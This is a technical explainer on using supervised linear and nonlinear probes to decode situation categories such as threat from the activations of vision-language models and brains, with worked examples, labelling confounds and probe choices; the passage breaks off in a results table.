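# Reading threat and other situation categories from model activations with supervised probes

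## What it means to read a situation category from activations

A supervised probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a neural network's activations, which are its internal numbers. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech in language models and for object classes in image models. The label can also be a situation category, a class of scenes grouped by what they mean for someone in them, regardless of the objects they show. The main example is threat, a situation that could harm someone, as opposed to safety. Threat in this sense is a property of the scene, so it differs from fear, which is a felt state, and from a harmful request that a user types into a chatbot.

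A model that wrongly labels a scene hazardous or safe may still have activations that differ between dangerous and safe scenes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in two open models with 355 pairs of edited photographs. Each pair showed the same cut-out construction worker near an excavator in one image and well clear of it in the other, and the prompt asked for one word, HAZARD or SAFE. One of the models, InternVL3.5-8B, answered HAZARD for all 710 images. A linear probe on its activations still separated the near images from the far ones with an AUROC of 0.913, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

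The method has two origins, one in neuroscience and one in machine learning. Neuroscientists trained classifiers on patterns of brain activity to identify what a person was looking at, and researchers first decoded threat from such recordings. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue that people who study brains and people who study artificial networks face the same problem and can share tools, including decoding. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to every layer of an image-recognition network. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without influencing what they measure. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces parallel work on language back to 2015, when the first such studies looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors.

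### Activations, layers and the parts of a vision-language model

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of steps called layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives. The activations for one input at one layer form a long list, or vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fitting a probe means looking for a boundary in that space with threatening scenes on one side and safe scenes on the other.

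Most current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks its input into tokens (pieces of words, or pieces of an image) and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer. *CueClash* (2026), a study of how models judge depth in pictures, calls this vector a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. In simplified form, following Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals:

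h(layer k) = h(layer k−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part of each layer moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network, transforms each token separately. Because each layer adds its output to what is already there, information written by an early layer can remain many layers later, even if no later computation uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can pick up this leftover information.

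The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical vision-language model, which has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches 14 pixels across and computes a vector for each. A connecting layer, the projector (called the "merger" in the report), compresses the vectors from each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the size that the language model accepts. An image of 448 by 448 pixels therefore gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and 256 image tokens. The language model processes these tokens together with the words of the question and produces the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, Zhou recorded activations at all 32 blocks of the vision encoder, at the projector and at all 28 language layers, so a claim that "the model's activations" carry some category is incomplete without the location where they were recorded.

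The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer design that keeps the same three parts but also feeds visual information from several encoder layers straight into corresponding layers of the language model. The projector is then no longer the only route into the language model, so a weak readout at the projector would not show that the language model lacks the information.

### A linear probe, worked by hand

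For two categories the usual probe is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps w·h + b to a value p between 0 and 1. This value is the probe's readout, its estimate of the probability that the scene is a threat. Training adjusts w and b on labelled scenes until p is high for the threatening ones and low for the safe ones.

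Suppose that a layer had only two activations and that training had settled on w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A new scene with activations (2, 1) gives z = 2·2 − 1·1 − 1 = 2, and p = 0.88, so the probe classes it as a threat. A scene with activations (0, 1) gives z = −2 and p = 0.12. The border between the two verdicts is the line where z = 0. A real probe does the same sum over thousands of activations, and its border is a flat surface in place of a line. Here are six invented scenes, none of them from the training set:

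| Scene | True category | Activations | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | threat | (3, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | threat | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| C | threat | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| D | safe | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| E | safe | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| F | safe | (0, 2) | −3 | 0.05 |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on each class. With the cut at p = 0.5, the probe classifies two of the three threats and two of the three safe scenes correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.67. Plain accuracy is the same here, but it misleads when one class is rare. On ninety safe scenes and ten threats, a probe that always outputs "safe" has an accuracy of 0.9 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

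AUROC ignores the cut and looks only at the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (a threat) scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The table allows nine pairings of a threat with a safe scene, and only one, C with D, comes out in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is another way of computing the same number.)

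Balanced accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. Raising b from −1 to 3 in the example adds 4 to every z. All six scenes then count as threats and the balanced accuracy drops to 0.5, but the AUROC stays at 0.89 because the order has not changed. The same happened with InternVL's answers in Zhou's experiment. Their balanced accuracy was 0.500, but the model's underlying score for HAZARD against SAFE still ranked near images above far ones slightly more often than chance, with an AUROC of 0.633. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.633 for the answer score and 0.913 for the probe. That gap is still large, but smaller than the unbroken run of HAZARD answers suggests. For the other model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was 0.681 for the answer score and 0.824 for the probe.

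### Why a simple probe tells more than a powerful one

No layer can add information about the scene that the pixels lack, but the information can become easier to read from one layer to the next. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw file code. The code holds more information than the picture, but nobody could find the lion in it quickly. In ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, their probes for the object class were wrong on 99% of validation images when applied to the pixels and on 31% when applied after the last block of layers.

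A linear probe does very little computation, so when it succeeds, the network already represents the category in a form that is easy to read linearly. Many researchers make the stronger assumption that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If so, w estimates the direction for threat. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

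More flexible probes find more, but their results are harder to interpret. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used small non-linear networks as probes on pictures altered so that the true count of something differed from the familiar one. In 62.5% of the cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar count, an accurate probe on at least one intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half. This looks like the excavator result in another task. But a non-linear probe can work out a property from information that the network never combined, so the Qwen finding is weaker evidence of how the network itself organises the count than a linear result would be.

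### Why threat is harder than "dog" or "red"

A snake in the grass, a car heading for a pedestrian and a crane load hanging over a path are all threats, but they have almost nothing visible in common. Redness, by contrast, is directly visible in the pixels, and dogs, though more varied, share muzzles, fur and a general build. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that can be identified across different instances and contexts, and their examples include "a dog" and "the colour red". By that standard, a probe that works on snakes but fails on crane loads is detecting snakes rather than threats in general.

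Threat also tends to depend on a relation between things. An excavator endangers a worker inside its swing radius but not one on the far side of the site. The two images in each of Zhou's pairs have the same worker, machine and background, so a detector of single objects could not tell them apart. The objects were easy to decode from Qwen, with probes reaching an AUROC of 1.000 for the presence of a worker at the projector and 0.999 for an excavator in the vision encoder. The probe for near versus far reached about 0.70 at best inside the encoder and peaked at 0.82 in language layer 21. The object probes used a different and smaller set of images, so the gap is only a rough measure of difficulty, but the late peak fits the idea that a relation takes more computation than an object does.

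The fixed near/far probe also failed to carry over to unedited photographs. Zhou applied it to 140 site photographs, half of which showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius according to human annotators, and its AUROC was 0.521, about chance. The object probes carried over to the same photographs with almost no loss.

### Three senses of "learned"

People say that a network has "learned" threat, and the word covers at least three different processes.

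One is the network's ordinary training. Developers of a vision-language model set a training objective and supply data. As Barez and colleagues put it, these specify how the model learns but not what it learns. Any grouping of scenes by danger would have to be a by-product, learned because it helped the model caption images, answer questions or name objects.

Unlike an image model in ordinary training, an animal or a person can learn threat through aversive experience. In the classic laboratory procedure, a tone comes just before a mild shock, and after a few repetitions the tone alone sets off a defensive response. An image model may process thousands of pictures of snakes, but nothing aversive follows them, so reading threat accurately from its activations is not evidence that it has acquired a fear.

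A probe learns from the labels that a researcher gives it. Belinkov stresses that the network and the probe are trained separately, usually on different data with different labels. The probe in the excavator study learned to tell near placements from far ones, because the distance between worker and machine in the image determined the labels. Zhou calls one of these two classes HAZARD. A probe can also do well when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which looked for visual structure inside language models, included a random model among its controls to rule out such shortcuts.

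### Decodable, specific, used

Suppose, then, that a probe separates threatening scenes from safe ones. Writers often slide from that result through three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that the category is decodable, meaning a stated type of probe can predict it from the activations on examples outside its training set. A held-out score above chance is enough to support this claim, provided related examples stay on the same side of the split. Zhou kept both images of a pair together so that no probe could score well by recognising a scene from training. A low score does not prove that the activations lack the information, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

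Showing that the probe reads threat, rather than a correlate of threat, requires further evidence. A correlate is a property that tends to occur with the category in the data. If every threatening picture in a set shows a snake and every safe one shows a rabbit, a snake detector gets a perfect score. Three kinds of evidence would help: examples in which the category and its likely correlates don't occur together, tests on new kinds of threat without retraining the probe, and control tasks, which measure how well the same procedure does on arbitrary labels. The excavator pairs provide the first kind, because the machine, the background and the worker's clothes cannot explain the result. But the probe failed on real photographs, so it may not have detected anything as general as being within reach of a machine, let alone threat.

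The strongest claim is that the model uses the information when it produces its answer. Even a high probe score can't establish this, because the probe plays no part in the model's output. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for a property, so the model had no reason to learn it, yet probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which a researcher changes the activations in a way that targets the category and checks whether the answers change. A null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold the same information in more than one place, and its answers can stay the same after a researcher removes one copy.

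## Choosing the category, the labels and the examples

The meaning of a good probe score depends on who labelled the scenes and how, though this causes little trouble for most visual properties. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Down the Rashomon Hole* (2026), a report on a symposium about emotion in the brain, Mohith Varma points out that a researcher can check whether someone saw a red circle. But the same "fear-inducing" clip may scare one viewer and barely affect another, and no outside fact settles who is right. Threat is somewhat easier to label than fear because it belongs to the scene and not to the viewer, but someone still has to decide which scenes count as threatening.

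### Whose judgement the labels record

A photograph of a harmless grass snake crossing a path beside a picnicker could be labelled threatening or safe, depending on how the label is assigned. Many people would rate it as threatening, but a snake keeper would not. The scene is safe under a written rule such as "a venomous snake within two metres of a person". It is also safe if the label depends on visible harm, because nobody in the picture gets hurt.

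Emotion researchers mostly show pictures or clips to a group, average the ratings and keep the material that gets the intended response. A probe that succeeds on such labels shows that the activations predict what this group finds threatening on average, including any mistakes its members share. Another group might label the same material differently. For example, in *The Set of Fear Inducing Pictures (SFIP)*, a collection of photographs for research on phobias, people with and without particular fears rated the same pictures. Those who feared spiders reported stronger negative emotions in response to the pictures of spiders and bugs than those who didn't.

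Labels can instead come from one person. In *First Steps in Using Multi-Voxel Pattern Analysis to Disentangle Neural Processes*, Visser, Haver and colleagues (2016) showed drawings of a flower gradually turning into a spider to 18 people with a strong fear of spiders and 20 with little. The fearful group called more of the ambiguous drawings spiders. The researchers also trained a classifier on each person's brain activity while they viewed clear photographs of spiders and flowers, then applied it to their brain activity for the drawings. Its classifications did not show the same difference between the groups in any region they examined. This may be because the classifier was weak, since they had only seven photographs of each kind to train and test it on.

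In a brain study, the recorded activity comes from the person who gave the ratings, but a probe on a network predicts ratings that someone else gave. The same activations could support one probe trained on a spider phobic's ratings and another trained on a snake keeper's, provided they carry the visual features behind both sets of judgements. Predicting one person's ratings across many pictures (a "fear profile") therefore shows that the activations carry those features, but not whether the network shares the person's view.

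Researchers can also use ratings to compare people rather than pictures. In *How do you perceive threat?*, Fernandes, Portugal and colleagues (2019) showed 34 people in a brain scanner photographs of armed men, then asked them how large and how close the threat felt, and how hard it would be to escape or hide. They added up each person's answers to get one score for guns pointed at the viewer and another for guns pointed away. With ten-fold cross-validation, predictions from brain activity correlated with the scores at 0.56 for guns pointed away. The correlation for guns pointed at the viewer was 0.27, which was not statistically significant. The model predicted which people felt more threatened, but it could not predict which pictures were more threatening because it had no scores for single pictures.

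Bodily responses do not always match reported fear, so measuring them does not solve the labelling problem. In *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats*, skin responses rose with people's fear ratings for pictures of heights but were less closely linked to those ratings for pictures of venomous snakes. A researcher who labelled the snake pictures by skin response would train a different probe from one who labelled them by fear ratings.

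A written safety rule lets two annotators who disagree go back to the scene and check. In Zhou's excavator study, annotators applied such a rule when they judged whether a worker stood inside the machine's operating radius. A successful probe would then show that the activations contain information about the rule's condition, here the worker's distance relative to the machine's reach. It would show less about threat in general, since the rule might count a worker beside a parked excavator with its engine off as threatened. Rules can also depend on facts that an image doesn't show, such as whether a snake is venomous or a load is properly fastened. A probe may then score low because the image lacks the information, rather than because the network fails to represent it.

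With video, an annotator can mark the moment when harm becomes visible, such as when a car strikes a cyclist. If a probe separates the frames before and after this mark, it detects danger, meaning harm that is visibly occurring, though it might detect only the sudden motion of a collision. To study threat, the researcher would have to take positive examples from the seconds before the mark and negative examples from uneventful recordings. Success would show that the activations carry signs that tend to come before harm. But this scheme would count near misses as safe, although anyone watching would call them threatening.

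The right source of labels depends on the claim the researcher wants to make, and mixing sources is risky. If a rule labels the building-site scenes, raters label the animal scenes, and the rule marks a larger share of scenes as threats, the probe can use the presence of a building site to predict the label. To see which of two labelling methods the probe follows, researchers can label the same scenes with both and score the probe only on the scenes where the labels disagree.

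### Does the category have a signature of its own?

Researchers can label scenes as threatening or non-threatening whether or not a brain or a network treats either class as a unit. Neuroscientists have long argued over whether emotions such as fear are such units. They are debating felt states rather than classes of scenes, but much of the debate is about what a classifier's success proves, and that part also applies to threat.

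Researchers first looked for a separate brain region for each emotion, but this approach largely failed, according to Kragel and LaBar (2016) in *Decoding the Nature of Emotion in the Brain*. Kassam and colleagues, in *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, suggested that anger might still have a signature, in a pattern spread over many regions. Hoemann and colleagues, in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, call the general idea the fingerprints hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an emotion's signature can vary and still identify the emotion, just as a person's fingerprints vary with sweat and pressure but still identify the person.

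Decoding results seemed to support it. *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions* (Saarimäki et al., 2016) classified six emotions from brain activity, using short films in some sessions and mental imagery in others. The classifier generalized between the two methods and between people. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager et al.) pooled 148 studies with 2,159 participants. Its model picked the correct one of five emotions for 66% of the studies, with accuracy ranging from 43% to 86% depending on the emotion.

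The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and other constructionists interpret the same results differently. They hold that an emotion category is a population of varied instances that depend on context. A frightened person may run, freeze or attack, and the heart responds differently in each case. In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence*, Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett (2016) objected to Saarimäki and colleagues on statistical grounds, arguing that a pattern can separate the members of two categories without being one that the members share. Barrett (2017) compares such a pattern to the average American family size of 3.14 people, which no real family has.

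A small invented example shows that the objection is sound. Suppose a layer has three units, whose activations are (1, 0, 0) for snake scenes, (0, 1, 0) for traffic scenes, (0, 0, 1) for falling loads and (0, 0, 0) for safe scenes. A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) and b = −0.5 gives z = 0.5 for every threat and z = −0.5 for every safe scene, so it makes no errors. But it does this by adding together three separate detectors. The three kinds of threat have no active unit in common, and their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), never occurs in any scene.

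Leaving one kind of threat out of the training set shows this. Without the falling loads, the last activation is 0 in every training scene, so training that starts with all weights at zero never changes the last weight. The probe ends up with weights such as (1, 1, 0), and a falling load gives z = −0.5, which counts as safe. A probe that had learned a signature shared by all threats would still have detected the falling load. To claim more than a bundle of detectors, a researcher needs examples of several quite different kinds of threat, with at least one kind held back for testing.

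On this point, Saarimäki's transfer between films and imagery is better evidence than accuracy alone, but changing how fear is evoked is a milder test than changing what people fear. Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) ran the harder test in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*. They showed 21 people clips of about 20 seconds with spiders, heights or tense social encounters, and asked them to rate their fear after each one. Satpute told the 2026 symposium that the patterns for the three situations overlapped very little, according to Varma's report for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The sample was small, and noisy data can hide an overlap. The speakers at the symposium did not agree on an answer. LaBar described a study of 136 people in which whole-brain patterns predicted both the emotion category of the material and the emotion that people reported.

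### What clustering finds without the labels

If a category is a natural unit, an algorithm might find it without labels. Azari, Westlin and colleagues, including Barrett and Kragel, tested this on three datasets in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020). For each dataset, they trained a classifier on emotion labels and compared the result with unsupervised clustering, which groups examples by similarity alone and uses a statistical criterion to set the number of groups.

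| Data | People | Labels | Classifier accuracy | Chance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity while imagining spoken scenarios | 16 | Fear, sadness or happiness, as the experimenters intended | 46.1% | 33.3% | One to three per person, with the emotions mixed |
| Heart and circulation in daily life | 46 | Each person's three most used emotion words | 47.1% | Estimated by shuffling labels; the result was above it (p < 0.05) | Number varied by person, with the emotions mixed |
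| Ratings of film clips on 14 scales, such as pleasantness and safety | 853 | Nine emotions, from viewers' own choices | 47.0% | 11.1% | Three, with the emotions mixed |

The classifiers beat chance every time, although the clusters never matched the labels. A tidy set of labels can also leave out much of the data. The researchers labeled each of 2,185 film clips with the emotion that viewers chose most, then kept only emotions common enough to train on, which left nine of the original 34 emotions and 908 of the clips.

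It is unclear how much this result counts against the labels, because Azari and colleagues leave two explanations open. The emotion words may not match any stable biological category, or the measurements may be too noisy or too heavily compressed for clustering to find categories that do exist. The researchers tested their method on artificial brain data with known categories, and it recovered those categories better than chance even when the signal was very weak. But for eight of the 16 people in the brain study, the algorithm put all the trials into one cluster, so there was no grouping to compare with the labels. The algorithm also ran on compressed data that kept the directions of greatest variation, so it could have missed a real but small difference between emotions that lay outside those directions.

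The same caution applies to networks. Clustering a network's activations for pictures of snakes and dogs would probably sort them by animal, because that difference is large. A linear probe might still separate the threatening scenes from the safe ones along a direction in which the activations vary less. A failure to cluster by threat is therefore evidence against describing threat as one of the main ways the network organises scenes, but it doesn't refute a successful probe. Azari and colleagues recommend reporting both analyses and using many more distinct examples per category than most emotion studies have used.

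### Categories that become threatening

People also learn which categories to treat as threats, so a picture's label can change for a person while the picture stays the same. In an earlier experiment, pictures from one category predicted an unpleasant event, and activity patterns for those pictures then became more alike in the amygdala and in visual areas that respond to object categories. Cooper, Hennings and colleagues (2024) cited this result in *Semantic structures facilitate threat memory integration throughout the medial temporal lobe* and asked whether a category can become threatening indirectly.

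Their 35 participants first saw pictures of animals and tools. One category always came with a circle and the other with a square, and no picture appeared twice. Next, one of the shapes, shown on its own, predicted an electric shock. The participants then saw new animals and tools. Before the shocks, the researchers found no difference in how similar the activity patterns were within each category. Afterwards, the patterns for the category linked to the shocked shape were more alike than those for the other category, although no animal or tool had ever come with a shock. The effect faded within a day in the amygdala and the visual areas but lasted into the next day in the hippocampus and in the perirhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that helps store knowledge about objects.

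Skin responses, however, did not differ reliably between the two categories, and the participants did not expect shocks from either. Labels based on expectation of shock would have marked all the new pictures as safe, even though the brain patterns set one category apart. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the brain may record such a link without acting on it.

The shock was linked to animals for some participants and to tools for others. Across the whole group, neither kind of object went with threat, so a difference between animals and tools could not explain the result. A network with fixed weights cannot be given different histories of shocks, so the researcher has to choose pictures in which the kind of object does not predict threat.

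### Crossing the correlates with the label

Collections of threatening and safe pictures usually differ in many ways besides threat. The table lists common correlates of threat and, for each one, a threatening scene and a safe scene that would weaken the association.

| Correlate | Threat without it | Safe scene with it |
|---|---|---|
| Animal type (snakes, spiders) | A dog lunging at a child | A snake in a closed tank |
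| Weapons | A toddler at an open upstairs window | An antique pistol in a museum case |
| Darkness | A hiker on a crumbling cliff edge at noon | A family asleep in a dark bedroom |
| Blood | A hand reaching towards a running saw | A bag of donated blood on a shelf |
| Motion | A heavy shelf leaning over a sleeper | Children racing on a beach |
| Image source (news, stock photographs) | A staged threat from a stock library | A quiet street from a news archive |

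Image source is the easiest confound to miss. If the threat images come from news sites and the safe ones from stock libraries, a probe may separate them by resolution, compression or colour processing alone.

To cross a correlate with the label means to include every combination of the two. Suppose that a researcher wants to make sure that a probe does not simply detect snakes, and collects equal numbers of four kinds of scene:

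| Scene | Label | Shortcuts that get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Snake striking at a hiker's boot | Threat | "Dogs are threats, snakes are safe" |
| Snake in a closed tank, watched by a visitor | Safe | "Snakes are threats, dogs are safe"; "any animal is a threat" |
| Dog lunging at a child | Threat | "Snakes are threats, dogs are safe" |
| Dog asleep beside a child | Safe | "Dogs are threats, snakes are safe"; "any animal is a threat"; "no glass means threat" |

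When the examples include equal numbers of all four kinds of scene (threatening or safe, with or without a snake), a snake detector gets half of the threats and half of the safe scenes right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. If snakes appeared in 90% of the threats and 10% of the safe scenes, the same detector would score 0.9. Equal numbers therefore matter as much as including all four kinds.

The last shortcut in the table is still a problem, because crossing the animal with the label did not make glass equally common under both labels. A probe that calls every scene without glass a threat classifies both threats and one of the two kinds of safe scene correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. The researcher could add a dog growling harmlessly behind a glass door, a visitor's hand inside a venomous snake's tank, and more safe scenes without glass until the two labels are balanced for glass.

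Distance needs similar treatment, because nearness makes some things threatening but not others. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, participants rated their fear of a snake or a plant at three distances. Fear rose as the snake came closer but not as the plant did. Ratings of snakes alone could not have shown whether fear rose because something was closer or because something harmful was closer.

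Full crossing soon requires too many pictures. Treating each of the six correlates in the first table as present or absent gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the two labels double that to 128. At 20 pictures per combination, the researcher needs 2,560, many of them hard to find. It is more practical to cross the two or three correlates that a probe is most likely to rely on and match the others, which means making them equal on average under both labels.

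Fernandes and colleagues built a set of this kind from 84 photographs, half of a man with a gun and half of a man with a harmless object such as a camera or a tool. In each half, the object pointed at the viewer in 21 pictures and away in the other 21. The researchers matched guns and harmless objects for brightness, contrast, fine detail and complexity, balanced the ethnicity of the men and blurred their faces. They tried to distinguish guns from harmless objects using the brain activity of 38 people, separately for each direction. With each person held out in turn, balanced accuracy was 79% when the objects pointed at the viewer and 47% when they pointed away.

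Guns appeared in both comparisons, so the presence of a gun can't by itself explain why only one comparison worked. But the difference was smaller under ten-fold cross-validation, at 72% and 61%, or 55 and 46 correct classifications out of 76. People also rated the guns pointing at them as more arousing, so the classifier may have detected arousal.

This design would fail for a vision model if copied without changes, because the model is likely to represent guns clearly and a gun detector would score perfectly in both directions. The set would need safe scenes with guns, such as a rifle locked in a rack, and threats without guns, much as Zhou's edited pairs show the same excavator under both labels.

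## Recording activations and fitting the probe

Once the scenes have labels, a researcher runs each image through the frozen network, saves some of the activations and fits a probe to them. The researcher's choices during this process can change the probe's score a great deal, even though the network stays the same.

### Where to record

In a vision-language model, activations in the vision encoder show what the model extracts from the image alone, those in the projector show what it passes on, and those in the language layers show what it does with the image and text together. Combinations of features tend to become readable at later layers than single features. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) trained probes across the layers of Llama 3.2 90B on pictures of one odd digit among many others. The probes succeeded at earlier layers when colour alone set the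 digit apart than when shape or a combination of shape and colour did. A probe for threat at a single early layer could easily miss it.

Each layer holds one vector per token, but most probes need one vector per image. Joining all the vectors end to end is rarely practical. An image with 256 tokens and 2,048 activations per token would give 524,288 numbers at every layer. The usual shortcut is to average over the n image tokens:

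h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Averaging activations across patches discards position. Suppose an image has two patches and one activation responds to a lit indicator light. A truck with its left light on gives 1 and 0, and a truck with its right light on gives 0 and 1. Both average to 0.5, so no probe on the average could tell them apart.

Averaging a vision encoder's patches can discard information held in their arrangement. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests of six small models on pictures from a driving simulator. For pictures of a truck with its left or right indicator on, probes on the averaged patches did little better than chance. The researchers then averaged the left and right regions of each image separately and joined the two averages. For trucks 5 metres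 away, chance-corrected accuracy, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, reached about 0.85 in Ovis2.5 and 0.73 in Qwen3-VL. Since many threats depend on who is near what, a low score on averaged patches is weak evidence that an encoder lacks the relevant information.

In the language layers, the last token is worth examining separately because the model computes its next word from that token's vector. Theodoridis and colleagues joined this vector to the average of the image tokens. For nearby trucks, chance-corrected accuracy on the joint vector jumped from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 within one or two middle layers. A joint vector is useful for searching for information, but its score does not show which part carried it. Fitting separate probes to the image tokens and the last token would show where the information was.

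### What the prompt can add

In these language models, the state at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the image comes before the question, the states at the image tokens are the same whatever the question is. The last token comes after both, so its state can depend on the question. An instruction placed before the image can affect the language-layer states at all of these tokens. The vision encoder and projector process only the image in models of this design, so the prompt cannot affect their activations.

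A prompt can put the label into the activations if its wording differs between the classes. Suppose the threatening pictures come with "What is the danger here?" and the safe ones with "Describe this picture". A probe at the last token could then score perfectly without any information from the images. Replacing every image with the same grey square would expose the problem, because the score would stay high when it should fall to chance.

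The other way is harder to spot, because it can happen when every image has the same prompt. If the prompt is "Is this scene dangerous? Answer yes or no", the wording cannot separate the classes, but it makes the model prepare an answer. A probe at the last token may then read the coming "yes" or "no". A high score would show that the model can judge danger when asked, but not that it registers threat while doing something else. To test the second claim, the researcher could record at image tokens that come before the question, or use a neutral prompt such as "Describe this picture". Even with a neutral prompt, if the model's description includes the word "dangerous", activations recorded over the description will reflect that word.

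The question can also help the model find what matters in the image. Theodoridis and colleagues asked Ovis2.5, "Is there a pedestrian ahead?" For a pedestrian 50 metres away, chance-corrected accuracy rose by 32% between the first and last language layers, and they suggest the question helped in this way. Comparing a neutral question with one about danger would show how much a threat readout depends on the question.

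### Which probe to fit

The simplest probe uses the difference between the class means. Here m₁ is the average activation vector for threatening scenes and m₀ is the average for safe ones:

w = m₁ − m₀, b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2

The probe classifies a scene as a threat when w·h + b is above zero, which happens when h is closer to m₁ than to m₀. It has nothing to tune, so it works reasonably well with few examples, but it ignores how activations vary together. Suppose one activation equals threat plus brightness and a second equals brightness alone. Threats at three levels of brightness give (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), while safe scenes at the same levels give (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The class means are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so w = (1, 0) and b = −0.5. This probe misclassifies the dark threat and the bright safe scene.

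Logistic regression can do better here by settling on a direction such as (1, −1), which subtracts the brightness and gives 1 for every threat and 0 for every safe scene. Its second weight is as large as its first although the second activation carries no information about threat, so a large weight does not mark a "threat unit". Training a regularised version means finding the w and b that minimise

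−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ wⱼ²

where y is 1 for a threat and 0 for a safe scene, and p is the probe's readout. The first sum penalises confident mistakes, and the second penalises large weights. If λ is too small, the probe can fit accidents of the training set. If it is too large, the weights shrink until the probe barely responds to anything.

When the labels are ratings, say from 0 to 10, turning them into two classes wastes information. A sparse regression predicts the rating r directly, by minimising

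Σ (r − w·h − b)² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of activations to inspect. But neighbouring activations often carry the same information, and the regression may keep one of them almost arbitrarily, so the list can change when the researcher resamples the images.

Partial least squares handles overlapping activations differently. It starts with the direction that varies most closely with the ratings:

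w ∝ Σ (r − r̄)(h − h̄)

The bars denote averages over the training images. The method predicts the ratings from each image's position along this direction, removes that direction's contribution, and repeats the procedure on what is left for as many rounds as the researcher chooses. With only two classes, the first direction is the difference between the class means. The method suits small sets with many correlated activations, but its early rounds can pick up large differences that are only loosely related to threat.

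The output of either regression is unbounded, so a probe can produce absurd values for unfamiliar pictures. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to estimate the sizes of shapes as part of *MindSet*, a toolbox for testing image networks on findings from psychology. When they tested the decoders on a visual illusion, some estimates were ten times the actual size.

A small nonlinear network adds a layer between the activations and the readout:

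p = sigmoid(v·g(Wh + c) + b)

The probe uses the matrix W and the constants c to compute a set of intermediate values, applies the nonlinear function g to each, and takes a weighted sum of the results using v. It can learn that two activations signal a threat only in combination. However, it has many more weights than a linear probe. With 2,048 activations and 512 intermediate values, W alone has more than a million weights, compared with 2,048 for a linear probe.

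Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. Pimentel and colleagues later recommended reporting accuracy across a range of complexities. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. For threat, it makes sense to fit a linear probe first, because it supports a clearer claim, and to report a nonlinear one beside it.

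### Four probes on one task

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of probe on the same activations. It studied "mirages", answers about an image that a model also gives without the image. Each model answered every question once with the image and once without it. A reply counted as a mirage if the model gave the same answer both times in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the two replies' word lists). It counted as a non-mirage if the model said it was unsure or could not answer when it had no image.

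To reduce differences in subject matter, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. Whenever some versions produced a mirage and others did not, they kept one reply of each kind as a pair. Both members of a pair had the same image and nearly the same question. The probes were:

- logistic regression on one layer
- a two-layer nonlinear network with 512 intermediate values
- logistic regression on all layers joined end to end
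- logistic regression on the difference between the activations with the image and those without it

The table gives probe accuracy after training on the pairs, using activations from the residual stream (the running vector that each layer adds to). Each test set had at most 100 examples, split equally between the two classes, so chance is 50%. The last row gives the accuracy of a classifier that used only the words of the replies.

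| Probe | Ovis, radiology questions | Ovis, all questions | Qwen, radiology questions | Qwen, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Nonlinear network | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 60.4% |
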